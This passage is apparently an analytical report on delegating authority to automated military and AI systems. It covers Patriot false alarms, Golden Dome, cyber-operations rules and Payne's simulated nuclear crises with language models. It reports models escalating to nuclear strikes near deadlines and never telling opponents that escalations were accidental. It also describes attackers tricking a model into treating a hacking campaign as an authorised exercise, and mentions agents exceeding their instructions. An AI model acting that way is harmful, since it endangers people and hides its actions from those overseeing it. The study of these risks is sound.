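The Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that friendly flights far outnumbered real targets, which would have been a problem even for a well-trained crew. During the thirty days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each real target.

Suppose that Patriot detects every real missile and misclassifies one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, making it 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly flights. With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine real missiles, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine correct ones. Any given alarm would therefore have a 9 in 50, or 18 per cent, chance of being real. A crew that knows the computer is 99.9 per cent accurate could easily assume that an alarm is 99.9 per cent likely to be real.

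| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False targets | Chance an alarm is real, with 9 missiles | Chance an alarm is real, with 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% | 99.95% |

The error rates and the 900 missiles are assumptions. American Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 times that American Patriots opened fire. There may have been more than two false classifications, because crews did not fire at everything the computer classified as a missile. The Board also notes that with 60 Patriot units deployed, many aircraft passed several radars, so the system had millions of opportunities to make a mistake.

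Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were expected to land. Including these brings the total to 15 but changes the result only slightly. With an error rate of one in 1,000, only 27 per cent of alarms would be real.

Whether a crew should fire on such an alarm depends on how much protection they would lose by waiting. Suppose a mistaken shot does as much harm as a successful one prevents, and waiting would lose four-fifths of the protection. The threshold formula then favours firing if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 56 per cent. By that standard, a crew should hold fire if the computer errs once in 1,000 sorties and shoot if it errs once in 10,000, but crews don't know the error rate that precisely.

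The last column shows why the same machine can be safe in one war and dangerous in another. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, when most alarms would be real and people could not keep up. Iraq was nearly the opposite. A crisis before any fighting is more extreme still, because there are no real missiles and so every alarm is false, however accurate the computer is.

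Confirmation from a second battery is much weaker evidence if both batteries tend to make the same errors. Suppose that, in the case with 41 false targets and nine real ones, a second battery must also detect a missile before anyone fires. If its errors are independent of the first battery's, it will repeat only one false alarm in 1,000, and a confirmed alarm is more than 99 per cent likely to be real. If the same interference causes it to repeat half of the false alarms, about 20 false targets remain, and a confirmed alarm is only 31 per cent likely to be real. The officers dealing with the F/A-18 took agreement between two batteries as strong confirmation, but the batteries' errors may have been correlated.

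### Golden Dome and its dial

Golden Dome is meant to protect the United States from missile attack by joining existing defences, including Patriot, with new sensors and weapons, some of them in orbit. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said on 11 August 2026 that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expected them to want more of it as a fight sped up, because events would move faster than people could.

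Guetlein said the programme was using AI mainly to combine data from many sensors. The system also has to choose the best weapon for each threat, carry out the interception and assess whether it worked. He wants Patriot, the Navy's Aegis and other defences to operate as one system.

This plan addresses two weaknesses that appeared in Iraq. Operators would have intermediate settings instead of Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing choice, and the crew of a lone battery would no longer have to judge a target without the wider picture. But if the common software labels an airliner a cruise missile, every battery will show the same error, and their agreement will be no better evidence than that of the two batteries near Karbala.

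More settings also give people more to forget under pressure. The officer near Karbala had only two modes to remember, and still gave an order that meant something different in each. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors, shows the same difficulty outside air defence. *Machine Failing* recounts that the captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let crew at different stations take control, and the crew became confused about who was steering what. Golden Dome's operators will need to know at every moment which decisions the software is making, even though Guetlein expects the fight to be too fast for them.

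Making the level of automation adjustable also doesn't settle who may change it, or on what evidence. Setting it to full gives the software standing authority to fire, so the decision resembles a Soviet leader's decision to switch on Perimeter. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, covers such systems, but a commander who sees missiles getting through will have a strong reason to raise the level early.

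Much of the system does not exist yet. In April 2026 the Space Force announced that 12 companies had won contracts worth $3.2 billion for prototype orbital interceptors. The companies are competing in four stages and by August had finished the first, which covered design and component testing. Guetlein had not seen the results but had heard that all the companies would continue. In the later stages, they must produce an interceptor that can go into space and show that it works there and with the rest of Golden Dome. The target for a demonstration in orbit is 2028. Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production only after the interceptors had proved effective, affordable and possible to build in large numbers. The programme has announced one ground site, at Fort Story in Virginia.

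### The few minutes after launch

The orbital interceptors leave the least time for human decisions, because one of their tasks is to hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The missile is then bright and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. But an intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes.

Suppose a missile's boosters burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish its course, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. To hit the missile while its boosters are still burning, someone would have to decide to fire within 35 seconds. These figures are assumptions, but small changes to them would not leave time to consult the president.

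A government could gain more time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second for 100 seconds can cover 400 kilometres. That puts a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres within its reach, roughly a thousandth of the Earth's surface. Interceptors in low orbit cannot hover over a launch site, so the government would need about 1,000, evenly spread, to keep an average of one within reach. Cutting the flight time to 50 seconds raises the time for a decision from 35 to 85 seconds. It also halves the distance each interceptor can cover, which quarters the area and raises the number needed to about 4,000.

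If an enemy launched ten missiles at once from the same area instead of one, the defence would need about ten times as many interceptors to have one for each. Designers could reduce the total by choosing orbits that spend more time over likely launch sites, while spares and second shots would increase it. Either way, each extra second for a human decision requires a great deal more hardware, and automation is cheaper. Officials under pressure to prove that a programme is affordable will be tempted to save money by giving people less time to decide.

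### Whether defensive authority can escalate a conflict

Firing at an incoming missile seems to be the safest authority a government could give a machine, because an interceptor that hits its intended target destroys no territory and kills nobody.

A working defence can also reduce the pressure to act early by protecting the forces needed for retaliation, and its crews can shoot down a missile without knowing what warhead it carries. When Iran attacked Al Udeid in 2025, for example, Patriot crews stopped most of the missiles, nobody died, and the United States chose not to retaliate. But Iran had given notice of the attack and probably wanted the exchange to end there, so the good outcome was not due to the interceptors alone.

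The danger comes mainly from shooting at the wrong target. The victims in Iraq were allies, and the British and American governments investigated together. If an automated defence destroyed a Russian airliner or a Chinese transport aircraft during a crisis, the other government might not believe that it was an accident. The *Vincennes* incident did not start a war between the United States and Iran. No war followed in January 2020 either, when Iran was expecting an American attack and its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner, another case covered by *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people and automation in air defence. These outcomes are somewhat reassuring, but neither aircraft belonged to a nuclear power in a confrontation with the country that fired.

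A defensive system's routine operation can also alarm people enough to provoke an attack. Between the two shootdowns in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. No one was hurt. An enemy pilot would have had even less reason to hold fire.

Boost-phase defence adds the risk of hitting a space launch. A rocket carrying a satellite produces the same kind of bright plume as a missile, and an interceptor may have to be launched before the rocket's destination is clear. China and Russia launch dozens of rockets into orbit every year and have never launched a nuclear missile at the United States, so a launch from either country is far more likely to be a space launch than a nuclear attack. Prohibiting automatic fire in peacetime and relying on advance notice of launches would work well on an ordinary day, but less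 well in a crisis, when a government might bring forward the launch of a military satellite without announcing it.

Orbital interceptors may also be able to attack satellites. A satellite follows a predictable path, which can make it an easier target than a missile under power. In 2008 the US Navy used a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failing American satellite. Rivals would have to assume that hundreds of interceptors in orbit could do the same to the satellites that warn them of an attack. These rivals would also have a reason to destroy the interceptors first, since the interceptors would pass over their territory many times a day. American commanders who expected such a strike might increase the level of automation before they lost the chance to use the interceptors.

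The most serious objection is that a limited defence works better for a country that strikes first. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the defence can stop 50. If the rival attacks with all of them, 250 get through. If the United States strikes first and destroys four-fifths of the force, the rival has 60 left to retaliate with, and only 10 get through. The defence stops a sixth of the warheads in the first case and five-sixths in the second. A government about to strike would want its defences at full readiness, so a rival that learned of a move to full automation could take it as preparation for a strike, even though a government that only feared an attack would also increase automation.

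Defenders of the programme can reply that no American president would risk relying on a defence that had never faced a large attack, and that a rival with enough surviving warheads can overwhelm it anyway. They can add that refusing to automate would give the advantage to an enemy who fires many missiles at once. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, agrees that a mass attack requires a high level of automation and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail. Missing a real missile can be deadly, as it was in 1991, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that built up when the computer ran for long periods.

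These are good arguments for having a fully automatic setting, but they do less to answer a rival's fear of a first strike. That fear depends on what the rival believes American leaders might risk, and a rival with a small or vulnerable arsenal cannot count on overwhelming the defence. The rival also cannot see which setting is in use, so it has to plan for the most automatic one the system allows.

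Reducing a missile defence system's authority to fire automatically may be harder than expanding it. The Air Force could take away Patriot's authority in 2003 because the coalition was winning and the missile attacks had nearly stopped. If an automated defence destroyed a foreign aircraft by mistake while real missiles were still on the way, its commander would have to choose between risking another mistake and leaving a city undefended.

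## Standing authority for cyber operations

Missile defence crews have minutes to decide because the missile is already on its way. Cyber operators usually have months, but they can lose access to a target if the network's owner repairs a software flaw or unplugs a machine. American presidents have moved much of the authority for these operations from the White House to the Pentagon, partly so that the military can act before it loses access.

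### From presidential approval to delegation

President Obama set the earlier rules in October 2012 in a classified directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, or Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. The president had to specifically approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, serious damage, economic harm, significant retaliation against the United States and serious foreign policy problems. Almost any attack on a capable state might provoke retaliation, so in practice the requirement covered most important operations.

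PPD-20 also gave the defense secretary standing authority to order an "Emergency Cyber Action" against an imminent threat or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask the president. The threat had to endanger lives, critical infrastructure or essential government or military functions, and ordinary network defense had to be inadequate. The response had to be nonlethal, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences.

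That last condition made the emergency authority much narrower than it seemed. The secretary could not use it for operations with significant consequences, which were the main kind that needed the president's approval. It was mostly useful for operations that needed approval for another reason, such as their effects on computers inside the United States. Eisenhower's commanders could act without asking the president on similar grounds, but they had far more choice in what to do.

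President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018, after critics complained about its lengthy review process (CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*). He replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains largely secret. MeriTalk reported that Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year.

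Officials have disclosed its outline. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive" military operations. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, adds that the delegation covered actions below the use of force, or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. He notes that outsiders do not know how strictly the Pentagon defines "time-sensitive". The definition matters because a loose one could cover any operation that depends on a flaw that might soon be fixed.

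Congress has also given Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, standing permission to act. The law, as Chesney describes it, allows proportionate responses to ongoing and systematic attacks by China, North Korea, Russia or Iran. This is one of the few trigger conditions in the field that are public.

Under President Biden, officials prepared a revision of NSPM-13 that kept the delegation but added checks. The Pentagon would have to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and other agencies could formally object to operations that worried them. It is unclear from the public record how much of this remains in 2026.

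Since then, the pressure has been to act faster. The Record reported that Katherine Sutton, then the nominee to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, told senators that the government should re-evaluate NSPM-13 because attacks were getting faster and AI was coming. Once in office, she told a House committee that AI would let the military automate cyber activities "in lower risk areas" (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026), but she did not say which activities or whether a person would approve each one. Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected more in 2026, according to Nextgov (*Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). The figure does not separate attacks from defensive or supporting work, but no president could review that many missions individually.

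On 12 August 2026, Trump authorized private companies to help the government disrupt foreign criminal groups through cyber operations. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) reports that two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. The companies therefore hold no standing authority. But an autonomous tool used by a company will make many decisions under a single approval, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such tools could exceed the approved limits at machine speed.

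### Access that disappears without an attack

PPD-20 observed that an offensive operation could take considerable time and effort to prepare if the access and tools did not already exist. Governments therefore try to gain access long before they expect to need it, and must then maintain it. They may lose it if a software company fixes the flaw they relied on, a defender finds the intrusion, or the owner replaces the equipment, even if none of these people knew that an operation was planned.

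The software flaws and network access used in cyber operations can last for years, but some are lost much sooner. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers. The flaws had an average life of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Access to a particular network can end sooner because it depends on more than one flaw, but American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had been inside some American networks for at least five years.

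The RAND average implies a loss of about 1 per cent a month. If r is the monthly chance of losing access and t is the number of months waited, the share expected to remain is w = (1 − r)^t. The table uses this value of w in the threshold formula, with the harm from a mistaken attack equal to the damage the full capability would prevent (C = D = 100). The two higher rates are assumptions.

| Monthly chance of losing access | Threshold for a 1-month wait | 3-month wait | 6-month wait |
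|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

A high rate of loss can lower the threshold over months as much as a vulnerable missile base does, but it hardly matters over a day. If 10 per cent of the capability is lost each month, waiting 24 hours loses about a third of 1 per cent and leaves the threshold above 0.99, so ordinary decay does not justify skipping a call to the president.

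A crisis changes the rate at which intruders lose access, because defenders who expect an attack install overdue updates, search for intruders and disconnect important systems. If these precautions would eliminate half the access within two days, the threshold for a two-day wait falls to 0.67. They give the intruder's government a reason to act at once, even though the defender has harmed nobody and may not know that the intruder exists.

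However, using access often exposes it, which is a reason to hold back. An operation may succeed once and end years of spying through the same route, which is why PPD-20 told officials to weigh "intelligence gain or loss". If acting would forfeit intelligence worth V, the threshold becomes (C + V) / (C + (1 − w)D). With V at 20, a 10 per cent monthly loss and a six-month wait, the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.82. An intelligence officer is likely to insist on counting V, but an AI system told only to preserve the option of attack would leave it out unless someone had specified it.

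Withdrawing the authority is legally simple, since a president can cancel a memorandum with a signature, as Trump did with PPD-20. But software already inside a foreign network has to receive the order to stop, and it can't once the owner disconnects the network. If the software is permitted to act after losing contact, disconnecting the network, the defender's most sensible precaution, could trigger the attack.

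### Spying, defence or preparation for war

A government can break into a foreign network to read messages, to learn how the other side attacks, or to disable the network in a war. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) argued that even a defensive intrusion threatens its victim, because the same access could support an attack later. American rules reflect this overlap. PPD-20 defined intelligence collection to include information "that can be used for future operations", and the August 2026 memorandum describes surveillance in much the same way.

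The ambiguity about an intrusion's purpose is worse than the ambiguity about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. The missile's target finds out on impact, but an intrusion can remain unexplained for years, and the intruder can change its purpose without modifying it.

Sutton told Congress that China was placing disruptive capabilities inside American infrastructure so it could delay military deployments, and that this went far beyond espionage. That inference is reasonable where the network holds little worth stealing. But the Department of Defense's 2023 speech *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* describes American forces preparing "cyber capabilities to be used in crisis or conflict" as part of their daily work. A Chinese official could read this and draw the same conclusion about the United States.

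The same speech warned that cyber activity could cause inadvertent escalation where states lack the shared experience to interpret each other's intentions. Acton's concern about early-warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces also applies, because a spy who hacks into one to see what it detects also has the access needed to blind it.

### Software that answers an intrusion

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, list automated responses to cyber attacks among the ways a state could in effect let a machine start a war. How likely this is depends on where the response takes effect. Software that blocks a connection or isolates an infected computer acts on its owner's property. Its mistakes can do serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital's records, but they mostly affect the side using it. The authority to disrupt a computer in another country is very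 different, and PPD-20 treated the two separately.

Snowden told the journalist James Bamford in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind, which would detect and block foreign attacks and could strike back without a human decision. The agency declined to discuss it, and nobody has independently confirmed the account. Snowden's objection holds whether or not the system existed. An attacker in one country can make an attack appear to come from another, so an automatic counterstrike could hit the wrong country.

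Even people can misidentify the source of a cyber intrusion at first. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into several Pentagon computers. Some of the traffic came through the Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An automatic response would have gone out before the investigators had finished their first day of work.

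The Pentagon's lawyers also see a legal obstacle when officials cannot tell which state is responsible. A state may sometimes answer another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure, a proportionate response that would otherwise be unlawful, but it must target the responsible state. According to Chesney, the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it is "common" for officials to be unable to establish responsibility in the time available, and that countermeasures are then unavailable. Software that has to respond within seconds would have this problem constantly. Chesney suspects the government might sometimes act anyway, on the view that its response needed no special justification.

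Correct attribution would not remove the danger to third parties. Attackers commonly work through other people's computers, so a counterattack may disable a university or clinic that did not know its systems had been compromised. Effects can also spread. In 2017, Russian military hackers released destructive software known as NotPetya in Ukraine, and it disrupted shipping and drug companies around the world. PPD-20 had warned of effects "in locations other than the intended target" even from subtle operations.

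Two automated defences could also trigger each other. Suppose a criminal attacks country A from a rented server in country B. A's software disables the server, along with several others on the same network. B's software detects a real attack from A and counterattacks, after which each side has accurate evidence that the other is attacking it.

The exchange dies out or grows depending on how many new replies each reply provokes on average. If the average is 0.8, the exchange ends after about five replies in total. If it is 1.2, the tenth round has about five times as many replies as the first and, at ten seconds a round, happens in under two minutes. Neither government would know the average in advance, because it depends on the other's secret settings. No well-documented case exists of two states' defences entering such an exchange, but few states are known to have given their defences the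 authority to do so.

Supporters of automated defence reply that a human who has to approve every response will approve it too late. They have good evidence that AI-driven attacks can move faster than people. The Modern War Institute describes an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which an AI model did most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations, faster than any human team could have. People intervened at only a few points. In June 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

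This argument is convincing for automatic blocking but much less so for striking back, which helps only if it stops the attack. An attacker with thirty targets probably has another server and could continue from there. A defender who has isolated the affected machines usually has time to ask for approval before striking back. The exception is an attack that is about to cause deaths and can't be stopped from inside the network, which is close to the case PPD-20 reserved for the defense secretary.

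The Modern War Institute's article proposes that an autonomous system should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. It also proposes keeping the check on authority outside the AI model. The 2025 attackers had tricked the model into treating its work as part of an authorised defensive exercise, and an enemy might similarly trick a defensive system into treating its trigger condition as met. The pause suits a strike on a foreign computer, but for simple blocking it would leave the intruder free to continue while the system waited for authorisation.

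### The record on escalation

Researchers have not found a clear case in which a cyber operation by itself caused a war between states, which suggests that such operations do not easily lead to war. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, or about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. An earlier study by Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011.

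In a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were also markedly less willing to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with identical effects. Schneider separately reviewed six years of strategic wargames at the US Naval War College. In five of the six games, players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun, partly because they feared escalation. The games are ambiguous evidence because players who thought cyber attacks were safe would have used them earlier.

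Governments have sometimes used cyber operations to avoid using force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off an air strike and, according to press reports, the United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with missiles. A month earlier, Israel had bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

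Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation because they take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often temporary, and secrecy lets both sides avoid a public confrontation. Leaders have better tools for hurting an opponent quickly, and they can pretend that a cyber operation against them did no harm.

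The figures cover only operations that became public, and Valeriano and Jensen's data end in 2016, two years before NSPM-13. They show restraint during a period when American commanders mostly had to ask for permission. Few of the operations took place in a confrontation between nuclear powers, where a mistake would matter most.

The sample is also too small to rule out a rare disaster. If one operation in 10,000 led to armed conflict, there would be a 97 per cent chance of seeing none among 272. Across 8,000 such operations, the chance of at least one would be 55 per cent. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the actual risk, because most of Cyber Command's 8,000 missions were probably less provocative than the incidents in the data. Still, a few hundred cases without armed conflict are weak evidence about the risk from a force that acts thousands of times a year. It is somewhat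 reassuring that delegation has not led to a known war since 2018.

AI agents weaken some of the causes that the Lonergans identify. If software can prepare an intrusion in days, a government can mount many at once during a crisis without having planned them years before. Agents that share a model may also make the same error in every network they enter, and some agents went beyond their instructions in 2026. But a government that can quickly replace lost access loses less when a flaw is patched, so its w rises and it is under less pressure to use its current access immediately. Defenders with similar tools will find flaws and intruders faster, which lowers w. Nobody yet has the data to say which effect is larger.

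Many past intrusions did not escalate because the officials who discovered them discussed them and chose to do little or nothing. A government that gives software standing authority to strike back gives up that choice for every intrusion that meets the trigger condition, including those it would have preferred to ignore.

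## Language models in simulated crises

No government has publicly let a language model, an AI system that works by reading and writing text, decide on its own to use force, so evidence about how one might behave comes from simulated crises. In the most detailed experiment so far, one model was mostly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated to the level of nuclear strikes in every game with one. Standing authority often has an expiry date as a safeguard, so it matters whether an AI system would respond to that date as the model responded to a time limit.

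### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

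In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, but Payne gave each one a value so that he could measure escalation. Some of the steps were:

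| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
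| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a final warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also included random accidents. When a model chose an action valued at 125 or more, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned it was unintended.

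The models' choices took effect without anyone's approval, so the models were using authority and not just giving advice. But they acted as heads of government, whose authority had no trigger condition or limited scope and could not be revoked. The games therefore can't show whether a model would stay within the limits of delegated authority.

### Games with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

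The difference was greatest for GPT-5.2. Its median peak, the highest value it reached in a typical game, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold of 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. It also began to win when games had a deadline. The wins in this table exclude games that models played against themselves.

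| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A deadline made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as the other two models already were. Those models' average actions barely changed, so the result is mainly about GPT-5.2.

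In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for a mining concession that would go to whichever controlled more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, a swing of almost nine points.

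Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and two of them ended on the last turn with nuclear strikes. This clustering is weak evidence by itself, because open-ended games lasted 21.6 turns on average, longer than any of the deadlines, so many games would still have been running near the limit anyway. Eleven of the twelve deadline games ended in an outright win, which is stronger evidence because a win required somebody to make a decisive move before time ran out.

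### How much the deadline explains

GPT-5.2's change is unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a sample. The 17 per cent figure counts both sides of the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. If that game is counted once, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of five open-ended games and all eight deadline games. If the nine games with a crossing were chosen at random from the 13, there would be about a 0.7 per cent chance that they included all eight deadline games.

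However, the two groups of games differed in more than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios and cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The open-ended scenarios were about keeping allies and about a rising power challenging a declining one. In one deadline scenario, players read that they faced certain destruction if they did not strike first. In another, they read that their government faced overthrow and that "all options must be considered", right after a mention of the nuclear taboo. A model might escalate after reading these instructions even without a deadline.

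GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing Gemini in five of its eight deadline games but in only one of its open-ended games. Its record against Claude is a fairer comparison. It lost all three of those games without a deadline and won all three with one. The mining scenario is also useful evidence, because GPT-5.2 still reached values of 450 to 725 when the instructions did not mention nuclear weapons or national survival. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which the game did not enforce the first-strike deadline and GPT-5.2 chose restraint. Those rounds come closest to isolating the deadline's effect, but they are not among the nine open-ended games he analyses.

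The scoring made late escalation attractive. An all-out strike counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn, so a player who launched alone could win. An opponent also cannot retaliate against a move made on the last turn, which is why cooperation in repeated games often breaks down near a known end.

In the threshold formula, a deadline reduced w, the share of the capability that remains after waiting, to zero. The end of the game also reduced C, the harm from acting wrongly, because no retaliation could follow. With w at zero and D at 100, lowering C from 100 to 10 lowers the threshold for acting from 0.50 to 0.09. GPT-5.2 may simply have understood the rules, which would make its behaviour less mysterious. But a government could face the same risk if its instructions to an AI system left out what happens after the mission ends.

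Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, and the new ones may or may not respond to a deadline in the same way.

### Threats, strikes and accidents

Many readers know the study for its 95 per cent figure, which two reports describe differently. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in that share of scenarios. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for signalling, a much weaker act that includes putting forces on alert.

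The confusion between nuclear signalling and nuclear use begins in the paper, which gives 95 per cent for both. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games. The paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but it counts every action valued at 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If none of those games later included a strike, nuclear weapons would actually have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. That is still a very high rate, though Payne had no human players in the same game to compare it with.

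All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice to 1,000. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. The paper's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war, although some footnotes say it did. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn four of a first-strike game.

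The second accident shows that a limit on targets can offer little protection if equipment fails. GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the result was an attack on population centres. The accident rates in the game are invented, so they don't measure how often real equipment would fail. But a three-step error can turn several tactical strikes into all-out war, while the same error from the signalling step produces only a more serious threat.

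Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted the models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was unintended, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. If an AI system with standing authority behaved this way, whoever gave it that authority would have to discover the accident and explain it to the other side, possibly within minutes.

The models also never chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times. Only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. The scoring again partly explains why the models rarely backed down, because a player who took a lower action than its opponent lost territory. In a real crisis, a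 concession might gain a government something that these rules did not reward, such as a ceasefire.

### An expiry date as a deadline

Suppose a government authorises an AI system to disable an enemy's missile launchers if it detects preparations for an attack, and the authority expires at midnight on Sunday. On Saturday, the system detects ambiguous signs and waits for better evidence. At 11 p.m. on Sunday, it detects the same signs. If its instructions are to prevent an attack, and it predicts that it will be unable to do so after midnight, it has a reason to act now that it did not have on Saturday.

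This is an inference from Payne's results, since he did not test an expiring permission. In his games the whole crisis ended at the deadline, but when a permission expires, the crisis continues. The enemy can still retaliate, so C remains high. The grantor can also still order an attack after midnight, so the government keeps the capability even though the system has lost its authority to use it.

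Both differences should weaken the pressure to act, but only if the system takes them into account. A system may treat the expiry of its authority as the end of the game if it measures success by what it achieves before midnight, or if it has reason to doubt that anyone will take over, for instance because it has lost contact with headquarters. The expiry would then make a dangerous action more likely in the last hours, even if it still made the authority safer over a longer period.

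Researchers could test this by giving models the same crisis with the same stakes and randomly assigning them to three versions. In the first, the game would end after turn 15. In the second, only the model's authority would end after turn 15, and a person would take over. In the third, neither would end. If models escalated before turn 15 in the second version but not in the third, the expiry date would be acting as a deadline. Each model would have to be tested separately, because the effect was large in GPT-5.2 but Claude and Gemini showed little sign of it.

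### Advice and authority in other experiments

Most experiments with language models don't clearly distinguish between giving advice and having the authority to act. The researcher asks a model to choose an action and records the answer, whether the prompt calls the model an adviser or a head of state.

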